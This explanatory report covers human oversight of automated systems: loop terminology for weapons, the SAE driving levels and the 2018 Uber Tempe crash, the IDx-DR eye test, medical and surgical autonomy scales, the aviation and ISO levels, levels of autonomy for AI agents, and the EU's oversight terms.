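#### Meaningful human control

In *The End of the Loop*, US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) wants the Pentagon to stop using the loop terms to evaluate AI. DiNapoli makes the point about where the loop is drawn, and also objects that the terms set no minimum for the quality of a person's involvement. Under these terms, an operator who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on is as much in the loop as one who understands the evidence.

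Another objection is that the terms direct attention to the last person to touch the machine. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. Civilian investigators later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely, but nobody responsible for developing it faced any known consequences. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which lists Patriot among long-serving weapons with autonomous functions, similarly argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field.

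DiNapoli also complains that the loop puts the machine at the centre and people around it. This objection is more about imagery, and would not by itself change how anyone designs or fires a weapon.

DiNapoli instead proposes "meaningful human control" over how the military develops, selects and engages targets. This control would come from a combination of means at different stages of a weapon's development and use. The phrase was already common among campaigners. The philosopher Peter Asaro, whom DiNapoli cites, had set out conditions for a legitimate decision to kill, including that a trained and well-informed person has enough time to deliberate and is accountable for the decision.

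Asaro's conditions distinguish cases that the loop terms treat as the same. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado approved the attack, so they were in the loop. But it is hard to call their control meaningful, because they had a minute to decide, a poor picture of the airspace and training that discouraged doubt.

Under a standard of "meaningful human control", someone still has to decide how much time and information is enough, and Patriot's history gives reason for pessimism about that. For about 20 years, such systems had to remain under "positive human control", which nobody clearly defined. Hawley reports that officials confidently declared the requirement met even when that control amounted to little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". Leins and Kaspersen are as suspicious of "meaningful human control" as of "on the loop". DiNapoli holds that the Pentagon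 already applies the standard in effect, though in a disjointed form. If so, adopting the phrase might tidy up existing policy without changing how much time or information any crew gets.

A usable rule for a weapon like Patriot would probably need to forbid any launch without an explicit order to fire, and also specify what the person giving that order must be able to see, how long they must have, and which false alarms they must have practised on. Nobody has enough time for this against ballistic missiles, so for those the rule would have to state that the operator has at most a veto, and restrict where and when crews may use automatic mode.

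## Driving levels and the 2018 Tempe crash

Carmakers and regulators rate automated cars on a scale from 0 to 5. SAE International, an engineering body that writes vehicle standards, first issued the scale as J3016 in 2014, and the US road safety regulator adopted it in 2016. The scale has been more stable than the ten levels of 1978, several of which changed meaning as later writers shortened them. *J3016* (2016) revised the text heavily but kept the original levels' names, numbers and functional distinctions.

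### Four questions behind six levels

The levels depend on who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road and reacts to what happens there, who takes over when the automation cannot handle a situation, and whether the automation works only in certain conditions, such as on mapped streets or in dry weather. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain.

| Level | SAE's name | Who steers and controls speed? | Who watches the road? | Who takes over in trouble? | Where can the automation run? |
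|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The person | The person | The person | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The system does one, the person the other | The person | The person | Limited conditions |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The system | The person | The person | Limited conditions |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system | The system | The person, when the system asks | Limited conditions |
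| 4 | High driving automation | The system | The system | The system | Limited conditions |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The system | The system | The system | Wherever a person could drive |

A level applies to whichever feature is switched on, so one car can be at level 2 on a motorway and at level 0 in the next street.

The driver's role changes most between levels 2 and 3. A level 2 car may steer and brake for an hour without help, but the driver still has to watch for hazards, such as a child stepping off the kerb. At level 3 the system watches for hazards, and the driver may look away but must be ready to take over when alerted. At level 4 the system has to reach a safe state by itself, for example by stopping at the roadside.

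Drivers can easily look away from the road one level of automation before they are allowed to. De Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, explain that people who steer by hand need to look at the road at least every three seconds to stay in their lane. This is still true with adaptive cruise control, which only keeps a set distance from the car in front. Once the car also steers, nothing in the task itself makes the driver look up. In the studies they reviewed, people completed 12% more tasks on a display inside the car with adaptive cruise control than when driving by hand, and 161% more when the car also steered.

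SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021) defines a "role" as what the design expects of someone, not what they actually do. A driver who stops watching the road therefore still has the role of driver "even while s/he is neglecting it". Merat and colleagues would consider that driver out of the loop, but on SAE's scale the car is at level 2 whether the driver is alert or asleep.

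The standard also leaves out automatic emergency braking, stability control, some kinds of lane-keeping assistance and all warnings. SAE excludes these systems because they step in only for a moment, so they don't change who is driving. That is logical for a scale of roles, but it means a car can lose an important safeguard without changing its level, as happened in Tempe.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

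On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental driving software killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing. The car was driving itself round a test route, with one Uber employee, the vehicle operator, in the driver's seat.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. The table follows the timeline in its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

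| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the pedestrian | What it predicted or did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Placed her outside the car's path | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Predicted that she would stay still | Looked down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternately unknown object and vehicle | Switched between "still" and "moving along the next lane" | Looked down |
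| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Predicted "still", then "moving along the next lane" | Looked down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Placed her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer round her | Looked down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Placed her fully in the car's path, and held back the brakes for one second | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown | Was looking at the road |
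| 0.02 | Bicycle | Handed over control | Turned the wheel, at 39 mph |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but the software never correctly predicted her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. It treated an unknown object as stationary, and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. Her successive positions would have shown that she was walking steadily across the road. The software also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing the road away from a crosswalk, although operators met such pedestrians routinely and Uber trained them for it. In terms of the four-stage model, the car acquired the information but failed to analyse it.

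With 1.2 seconds left, the software registered an emergency, which Uber had defined as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or braking that built up faster than a set limit. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so it had programmed a one-second pause. During the pause, the software would check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator would take over, but the operator got no signal that the pause had begun. If hard braking could still prevent a collision after the pause, the car would brake hard. If not, it would sound an alert and slow gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact, so the default outcome in this emergency was a collision at close to full speed.

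The pause probably mattered far less than the car's failure to recognise her in the 4.4 seconds before it. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, braking at Uber's limit from the start of the emergency would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to under 20 mph if the brakes had reached that force instantly. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. When Uber re-ran the crash in simulation with software from September 2018, the car predicted her path and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

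The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber's software switched off whenever it was driving the car, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. With the factory system on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course, and a standard XC90 either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Volvo's emergency braking was the safeguard most likely to have saved the pedestrian's life, but J3016 doesn't count such systems towards a car's level of automation.

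The NTSB classed Uber's system as level 4 by intent, because Uber had designed it to do all the driving on a mapped route. At level 4, nobody has to watch the road or stand ready to take over. The operator in Tempe had to do both, which made her job much like that of a level 2 driver. The level described the product Uber was trying to build and did not reflect Uber's reliance on the operator in emergencies.

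### Watching a car that drives itself

The operator's phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads. On her first lap of the route, on the same road where the crash later happened, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, and nothing went wrong. A person steering by hand would have drifted out of the lane within seconds and learned not to look down for so long, but someone monitoring a car that usually drives well gets no such correction. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's test cars had driven it about 50,000 times.

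The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding, and concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. That conclusion is reasonable, but the estimate is a little generous because a driver who sees someone in the road brakes, whereas a monitor also has to judge whether the car has detected the person and is about to brake by itself. Uber expected operators to intervene when a collision was imminent, not merely because the software had misclassified something. Even a careful operator might have spent part of those few seconds waiting to see what the car would do. The air traffic controllers in Dekker and Woods's experiment faced the same difficulty.

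The NTSB summed up decades of research on monitoring automation by saying that "humans are very poor at this task". It had already found drivers' inattention and overreliance on automation among the probable causes of two crashes involving level 2 cars, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018.

#### What the board said about Uber

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian, who crossed outside a crosswalk with a high level of methamphetamine in her blood.

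Uber's testing division had no safety department and no dedicated safety manager. Cameras recorded its operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Nobody had reported the operator in the Tempe crash, and the investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her videos.

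In the autumn of 2017 Uber also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The second person had recorded unusual events on a laptop, and a new tablet made that simple enough for the operator to do alone. The change let Uber run more test cars, but it removed a second observer whose presence would have made it harder for the operator to watch television.

It is debatable whether the operator's failure should come first in the list of causes. She broke a clear rule, and streaming a programme is worse than letting one's mind wander. But the board called prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and an employer can plan for typical effects. A replacement would have had the same monotonous job, unwatched camera and software.

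After the crash, Uber monitored its test drivers more closely and also changed their job. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, and a new camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber left Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second pause. It also cut the maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph.

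Arizona had also relied on the human operator. An order of 1 March 2018 required any company testing a car with nobody inside to state in writing, among other things, that the car could reach a safe state if its system failed. Companies with an operator on board were exempt from this requirement, so Uber filed no statement.

### Do drivers of level 2 cars pay less attention?

One crash cannot show how most people behave. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) combined 41 studies, with 1,482 participants in total, that compared manual driving with level 2 automation. Nineteen were done on roads and 22 in simulators. To put different measurements on one scale, they divided each difference between manual and automated driving by a measure of how widely the results varied. On this scale, a difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

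| Outcome | Size of the difference | Result with level 2 automation |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 0.04 | No detectable change |
| Looking away from the road | 0.51 | More |
| Doing other tasks, all studies | 0.28 | More |
| Doing other tasks, simulators only | 0.76 | More |
| Doing other tasks, roads only | 0.11 | No detectable change |

The result for looking away is the most solid. Vasta and Biondi found no sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor striking results over dull ones, and no detectable difference between road and simulator studies. The result for other tasks, such as texting, is much weaker. It came mainly from three groups of people in simulators, and it showed signs of publication bias. However, the road studies may have missed a real effect, because in most of them researchers were watching the drivers or had restricted phone use. In the two studies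 that compared drivers by experience, only those already used to the automation did more other tasks while it was on.

The workload result is an average of measures that disagree. Reaction-time tests suggested that level 2 driving was slightly more demanding than manual driving. People's own ratings suggested it was less demanding, but that difference could have been due to chance. Slow reactions are also hard to interpret, because they can result from either overload or boredom.

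Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers look away to relieve the boredom of supervising, which makes it odd that the drivers' workload didn't fall. Perhaps the extra glances and tasks bring it back up to a comfortable level, but the combined figures aren't enough to confirm that.

The earlier review by de Winter and colleagues had found a large drop in workload. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the workload of manual driving at 43.5, adaptive cruise control at 38.6 and highly automated driving at 22.7. Many of the highly automated cars in that review did not require drivers to watch the road constantly, whereas level 2 does. The two reviews used different studies and measures, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that automation makes driving easier mainly when it also frees people from watching the road.

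However, automation does not have to make people less aware. De Winter and colleagues found that drivers who had a reason or instructions to look for objects around them could notice more with automation than without it. Drivers became less aware when they turned to something unrelated to driving.

### Driverless taxis, level 3 cars and remote staff

Some companies have since removed the person from the driver's seat. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, describes Waymo's cars as level 4 and says level 5 is hard to achieve. Walford (2026), in *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans*, reports an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. The cars were in 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The institute also found that the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles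 needs improvement. Still, a difference that large is good evidence that a car can be safer with nobody at the wheel, at least on the streets where its makers have chosen to run it.

Level 3 has spread more slowly. Honda began leasing a level 3 car in Japan in 2021, and Mercedes-Benz began selling a level 3 system in Germany in 2022, both for slow traffic on motorways. Drivers using these systems do not have to watch the road but must take over when asked, so experiments on taking over from automation are most relevant to this level. There is little evidence on level 3 from real roads. Vasta and Biondi left it out of their analysis partly because they found only one road experiment that compared it with manual driving.

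The levels have never set a standard of safety, so a car could meet the definition of level 4 and still drive badly. In 2019 the NTSB complained that the US had no safety standards for automated driving systems, only a voluntary scheme in which companies assessed themselves. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that China now has a mandatory national safety standard for these systems.

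SAE International and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the last major revision of J3016 in 2021. SAE's *sae revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists the main changes, including a clearer distinction between levels 3 and 4 and new terms for remote support. Another revision is under way. The catalogue entry for the ISO version, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), marks it as due for revision. The German standards institute's project page, DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, gives August 2023 as the start of work on a successor.

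Remote support can come from a remote driver, who steers and brakes from a distance, or a remote assistant, who only gives the car information or advice and leaves the driving to the software. For example, a driverless taxi might stop at roadworks because the only way past crosses a solid line. The assistant checks the car's cameras and confirms that it may cross, and the car then drives itself round. The car needs the assistant's approval for that one decision, so if nobody answers, it stays where it is, which is usually safe for the passenger but may block an ambulance.

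An assistant who waits for requests is not monitoring the car and can help only with problems that the software detects. The software in Tempe did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, so a request for advice would have come too late.

J3016 defines remote assistance, but its levels do not reflect how much of it a car needs. A taxi that needs advice once a month and one that needs it every ten minutes can both be level 4. The level also does not depend on whether a fleet has one assistant for every three cars or one for every hundred, although a passenger stuck behind the roadworks would probably wait much longer in the second fleet.

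## Autonomy scales for medicine and other fields

Roboticists, aviation regulators and software researchers have drawn up their own numbered scales, several modelled on the driving levels. Such scales are hard to apply to medicine because its tasks range from reading a photograph to cutting bone. One of the best-known "autonomous" medical products is a test for diabetic eye disease that has no moving parts and does not treat patients.

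### A test for diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. More than 24,000 people in the United States lose some of their sight to it each year. Early treatment works best, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that looks for the disease in photographs taken at primary care clinics. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) call it the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine (*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*). Its maker has since renamed it LumineticsCore (*Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*).

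A clinic staff member photographs each eye twice and sends the four images to the maker's server. One algorithm checks whether the images are good enough and, if not, gives the operator the reason. If the images stay too poor, the system gives no result. Another algorithm searches the images for signs of disease, such as small bleeds and fatty deposits, and combines its findings into a single result. The doctor then receives one of two messages, reproduced in Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*. Either the patient has more than mild retinopathy and needs a referral to an eye specialist, or the test is negative and the patient should repeat it in 12 months.

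No clinician has to interpret the images. Under the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reprints, the doctor should still review the result and immediately refer a patient who tests positive. A patient with no result needs a new test or a referral, and the doctor should strongly encourage a patient who tests negative to be tested again later.

The default outcome therefore depends on the result. A positive result leads to a referral only if the doctor acts on it, and a specialist then examines the patient's eyes before treating them. A negative result takes effect without further action, because the patient goes home and nobody looks at the photographs. Specialists can catch the software's false alarms but not the cases it misses, much like the benefits caseworker who sees only the households the system flags. Missed cases are the more dangerous errors for this disease because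 they can delay treatment, whereas a false alarm leads to an unnecessary examination.

#### The trial

The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye operated the cameras after four hours of training. At the same visit, a professional photographer took wider, three-dimensional images and a scan of the retina's thickness. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded these by majority vote, without seeing the software's results. Both the software and the readers produced a result for 819 patients.

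| | Readers found more than mild disease | Readers did not |
|---|---|---|
| Software positive | 173 | 65 |
| Software negative | 25 | 556 |

The software found 173 of 198 cases, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 patients, a specificity of 89.5%. The trial had recruited extra patients with high blood sugar to get more cases of disease, and correcting for this changed the figures to 87.2% and 90.7%. The software beat the targets set in advance, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, although the margin of error for sensitivity extends down to 81.8%.

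A doctor with one patient's result needs to know how likely that result is to be right. In the trial, 73% of positive results and 96% of negative ones were right. These percentages depend on how common the disease is, and about a quarter of the trial's patients had it. In a clinic where only a tenth of patients had it, the same error rates would make slightly more than half of the positive results false alarms, while over 98% of the negative ones would be right.

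None of the 25 missed cases was among the most severe grades of retinopathy. But the software missed three of the 19 patients whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina, which threatens sight. Another 33 patients had images too poor for a result, and ten of them had the disease, so the instruction to retest or refer such patients is important.

Abràmoff founded the company that makes the test, but the independent readers, preset targets and software that nobody could alter during the trial left little room for bias. A larger limitation is that the trial measured accuracy, not whether patients went to a specialist or kept their sight. Abràmoff and colleagues also cite studies in which ophthalmologists found only 33%, 34% or 73% of cases by the same standard. Those doctors examined different patients, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that specialists miss cases too.

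The FDA judged the risk from missed cases acceptable partly because the disease progresses slowly, so a later test may find it. The agency also expected some patients with false negatives to see an eye specialist anyway for a yearly check. That safeguard is weak because the test is most useful to people who skip those checks.

### Who answers for a missed case

When AI only suggests a diagnosis, most legal experts hold the clinician responsible for the final decision, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*. The maker of IDx-DR, however, accepts liability itself. *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, by Abramoff, Tobey and Char, defines autonomous medical AI as systems that make clinical decisions without human oversight and whose creator assumes medical liability. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes the IDx-DR maker's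 liability as contractual and calls the arrangement innovative but exceptional. The driving levels, by contrast, are based on four questions, none of which concerns liability.

The doctor may still be liable for some errors. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (Saenz, Harned and colleagues, 2023) describes eight scenarios that legal scholars worked through. A doctor might be liable in only two of them. In the first, the software correctly recommends standard care and the doctor ignores it. In the second, the doctor follows the software's wrong advice to depart from standard care, although mock jurors often excused this. A doctor who receives a positive result and never refers the patient is in the first situation, and the maker's promise would probably not help, because the software was right.

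Makers can be liable for negligence, for instance if they test software on the data used to train it, or for breach of contract if the software performs worse than they promised. But a test with a stated sensitivity of 87% will miss about 13 cases in every 100, so one missed patient does not prove a breach. Saenz and colleagues, who include Abràmoff, add that makers may negotiate a cap on what they owe. They expect liability to become clear only after courts have decided some lawsuits.

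### The billing scale: assistive, augmentative, autonomous

The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes that US doctors use to bill for services. Since 2021 it has sorted services that use AI into three classes, with three grades in the top class. The table follows the current wording in the AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026.

| Class | What the software produces | What the clinician does | Nearest role in the benefits office |
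|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Relevant data, with no score or conclusion | Interprets the data and writes the report | None |
| Augmentative | A new measure, such as a risk score | Uses the measure in managing the patient | None |
| Autonomous I | A diagnosis or a recommended treatment | Accepts or rejects it | Approval |
| Autonomous II | A recommendation that will take effect | Can stop it beforehand | Veto |
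| Autonomous III | Treatment that starts and continues automatically | Oversees the results and steps in to stop it | Monitoring, with later review |

Level I counts as autonomous even though a clinician must act before anything happens, and policy writers would call that clinician "in the loop". "Autonomous" here describes how the software reaches its conclusion, not whether the conclusion takes effect.

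The revision changed the two higher grades. In AMA's *Appendix S* (2025), level II software "initiates" diagnosis or treatment with an opportunity for override, but a physician might also have to act to carry it out. That wording could describe either a veto or an approval. The current version requires a "reasonable opportunity to negate the impending action". This is closer to the ample time of the 1978 scale than to the "restricted time" of 2000, though the AMA doesn't define "reasonable".

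Level III in the 2025 edition required the physician's "initiative to contest" treatment that the software had begun, so it was up to the clinician to object. The current wording keeps that requirement and adds that the clinician must review the software's performance, typically over many interventions. Software that adjusted a patient's insulin every few minutes would fit, because a doctor could judge it better from a month of blood sugar readings than from a single dose.

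The AMA lists retinal imaging as its example of an autonomous service but doesn't assign it a level. A positive result from IDx-DR fits level I, since the doctor has to make the referral, but a negative result fits none of the levels well, because the doctor has no action to approve or stop.

The scale ranks software by how much of the clinician's interpretive work it replaces, which is what a billing code has to reflect. The AMA revised it mainly because applicants could not tell the classes apart, especially assistive and augmentative software. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports 43 codes classified this way, up from one in 2021.

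### Levels for surgical robots

Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, noted that cars had defined levels of automation and medical robots had none, and proposed six.

| Level | Name | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | Follows the surgeon's commands, perhaps on a smaller scale | Controls every movement |
| 1 | Robot assistance | Guides or restrains the instrument | Keeps continuous control |
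| 2 | Task autonomy | Performs one task, such as a row of stitches | Starts the task, watches and intervenes as needed |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Works out strategies and carries one out | Selects or approves the strategy |
| 4 | High autonomy | Makes medical decisions and operates | Supervises, as with a trainee surgeon |
| 5 | Full autonomy | Performs an entire operation | Nothing |

*Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* still uses the scale and reports that nobody has yet reached level 5. The levels depend so heavily on surgery that the eye test is hard to place. It performs one narrow task that a person starts, which suggests level 2. But it also makes a medical decision, which suggests level 4, and it reads the images without a doctor's supervision, which suggests level 5.

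Even surgical robots are hard to place on the scale. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) used a revised version of the scale to classify 49 robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023. They put 42 at level 1, four at level 2 and three at level 3. Their level 1 includes robots that only copy the surgeon's movements, which Yang and colleagues had put at level 0.

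One of the three robots at level 3 cuts bone to fit a new knee or hip. Its software designs a plan for the patient's anatomy, and the robot then mills the bone while the surgeon watches. *Surgery 4.0* puts bone-milling robots at level 4 because they cut by themselves under supervision. Lee and colleagues reserve level 4 for robots that also choose the best plan and need the surgeon only to approve it. The ratings differ because one is based on carrying out the plan and the other on selecting it, and a single number cannot show a robot's autonomy at each stage.

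An international technical report on medical equipment avoids this problem by rating four functions separately: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes the scheme, whose functions closely resemble the four that Kaber and Endsley assigned to people and computers. Lee and colleagues object that the report concentrates on technical measures and neglects how surgeons and robots work together.

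### Does the analogy with driving hold?

Driving is a continuous task in which something has to control the car at every moment. Some surgery is similar, and on Yang and colleagues' scale the operator goes from continuous control at level 1 to starting and stopping a task at level 2. The eye test is a single decision in care that lasts for years, so it makes little sense to ask who is "driving" between tests.

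If the eye test produces no result, the clinic can repeat it or send the patient to a specialist. Nobody has to take over within seconds, so the experiments on sudden takeovers have little bearing on it. They are more relevant to a surgeon watching a robot mill bone, but the levels for surgical robots don't match those for cars. Lee and colleagues allow a level 4 robot to hand control back to the surgeon in extreme conditions, whereas a level 4 car must be able to operate without a driver taking over. A car can often stop safely, but a robot that stops halfway through an operation leaves the patient with an open wound.

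A medical autonomy level must also specify whether it describes a test, a treatment or a patient's whole care. The driving levels apply to a feature while it is switched on. IDx-DR reads its images without a doctor, but most of a patient's eye care still depends on people. The FDA warns that the test does not check for glaucoma, another disease that can cause blindness. In the trial, six patients with a possible sign of glaucoma received negative results, and Abràmoff and colleagues estimated that two of them had the disease. The software had worked as intended, but a negative result did not mean that a patient's eyes were healthy.

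Lee and colleagues conclude that risk depends on the procedure and that levels of autonomy cannot fully measure it. For example, one of the level 3 robots in the 2024 review harvests hair follicles for transplants, while some at level 1 operate inside the chest. Yang and colleagues expected the risk of harmful malfunctions to increase as robots did more and people oversaw them less. Other factors rarely stay the same, but if they did, this would be plausible because fewer people would be in a position to catch an error.

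The FDA puts all these robots in its moderate-risk class, along with the eye test. The level may be a poor guide to how well a device has been studied, since all three robots at level 3 had clinical test data, compared with 13 of the 42 at level 1. An autonomous test probably reduces the risk of blindness for a patient who would otherwise have no eye examination.

The most useful idea to borrow from driving is the operational design domain, the conditions in which the automation may run. IDx-DR is for adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and it works with one model of camera. It also rejects images that are too poor to read. A clinic can learn more about when to rely on the test from these limits than from any automation level from 0 to 5.

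### Aviation and the vocabulary standard

The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA (2026), ranks AI by its relationship to the person using it. At level 0, AI gathers and analyses information without a link to any decision. At level 1 it assists people, at level 2 it decides or acts under human oversight, and at level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. Draft guidance that EASA (2026) released for comment in June extends to level 3, where the user may be remote or absent.

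How much evidence EASA requires for a system depends on its level, the safety risk, and how far people rely on it. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone independently checks everything it produces, but it does need one if people use its output unchecked for safety work. EASA also tells regulators that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests asking whether that person could realistically do what is expected of them when something goes wrong.

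ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terminology published in 2022, has a more general table. Much like the driving scale, it rises from no automation through assistance and partial, conditional and high automation to full automation. It places autonomy above these levels and reserves the term for a system that can change its own goals or intended domain of use without outside control. By that definition, IDx-DR is automated but not autonomous, since it cannot expand its own task to include detecting glaucoma.

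### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks in several steps, for example by browsing the web and running code. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the role left to the user, who may be a person or another agent.

| Level | User's role | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help |
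| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and can pause the agent, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Resolves problems the agent cannot, and approves consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | Reads a log of the agent's activity, and can shut everything down |

If a user asks for a report on the economic effects of AI, a level 3 agent might ask what the report should contain, while a level 4 agent would choose a format and ask the user to confirm it. The user at level 4 has less power than the caseworker who must approve every suspension, because the agent asks only about actions that the user listed in advance or that it classes as consequential. If the agent misjudges an action as trivial, the user has no chance to refuse it.

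The role names are also easy to confuse with those on other scales. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant and the agent leads. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents alongside it a scale in which the AI is the consultant and works only when a person calls on it.

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a simple one run alone on a narrow task. They propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent will operate.

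Their proposed test blurs this distinction. An evaluator first runs the agent alone and rates it level 5 if it reaches the pass mark. If it fails, the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration until it passes. An agent that stops to ask permission would rightly fail the first round. But an agent built to run alone would also fail if it wasn't good enough, and it could then receive a lower level even though its design gave the user no say.

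*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five roles and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. This is a sensible starting point, but Feng and colleagues give an example that counts against relying on levels alone. A level 4 agent that can earn money by itself once its user clicks "approve" is about as risky as a level 5 agent that needs no click.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that accounts of the user's changing role overlook the mental effort each role demands. An approver has to judge each step as an expert would while remembering the agent's plan and what it has already done. Users who face one request after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. Feng and colleagues had recognised the danger of rubber-stamping but left open how to prevent it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend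 adding pauses that make users think, providing displays that help them catch up on the agent's work, and rotating the people who supervise it.

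## European Union rules and the attempt to define the loop terms by cause

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires anyone who builds a "high-risk" AI system, such as software that helps decide who receives public benefits, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. A person's presence is not enough, because someone who approves an AI agent's requests without reading them still counts as an approver. The Act's article on oversight does not use levels or the loop terms, although an EU expert group had defined the loop terms five years earlier.

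### The expert group's terms, 2019

The European Commission's group of AI experts published a draft of its ethics guidelines in December 2018 and delivered a revised version in March 2019. According to the Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), most commenters welcomed the guidelines as practical. The guidelines list three ways to achieve human oversight.

| Term | Ordinary policy usage | The expert group's definition |
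|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The system cannot act without some human action | A person has the capability to intervene in every decision cycle |
| On the loop | The system acts by itself, but a person could intervene | A person can intervene during the design cycle, and monitors the system's operation |
| In command | Not in common use | A person can oversee the system's overall activity, including its effects on society, and decide when and how to use it |

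The group uses "in the loop" to mean "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system". A caseworker who can veto each suspension of payments before five o'clock has that capability, so she is in the loop by this definition. In ordinary usage she is on the loop, because the payments stop if she does nothing. The group's term covers both approval and a veto, so it doesn't specify what happens if the person does nothing.

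The group may have meant something stricter, that a person actually acts in each cycle. It added that human intervention in every cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". That remark makes less sense if the group meant only the ability to intervene, since few people would object to being able to stop any decision.

The group's definition of "on the loop" differs even more from ordinary usage. It includes people who shape the system before anyone uses it, and mentions only monitoring during operation. The power to override a decision appears under "in command", as one example of what a person in command might arrange. A supervisor with a stop button, the standard example of someone on the loop, therefore fits the group's definition of "in command" at least as well.

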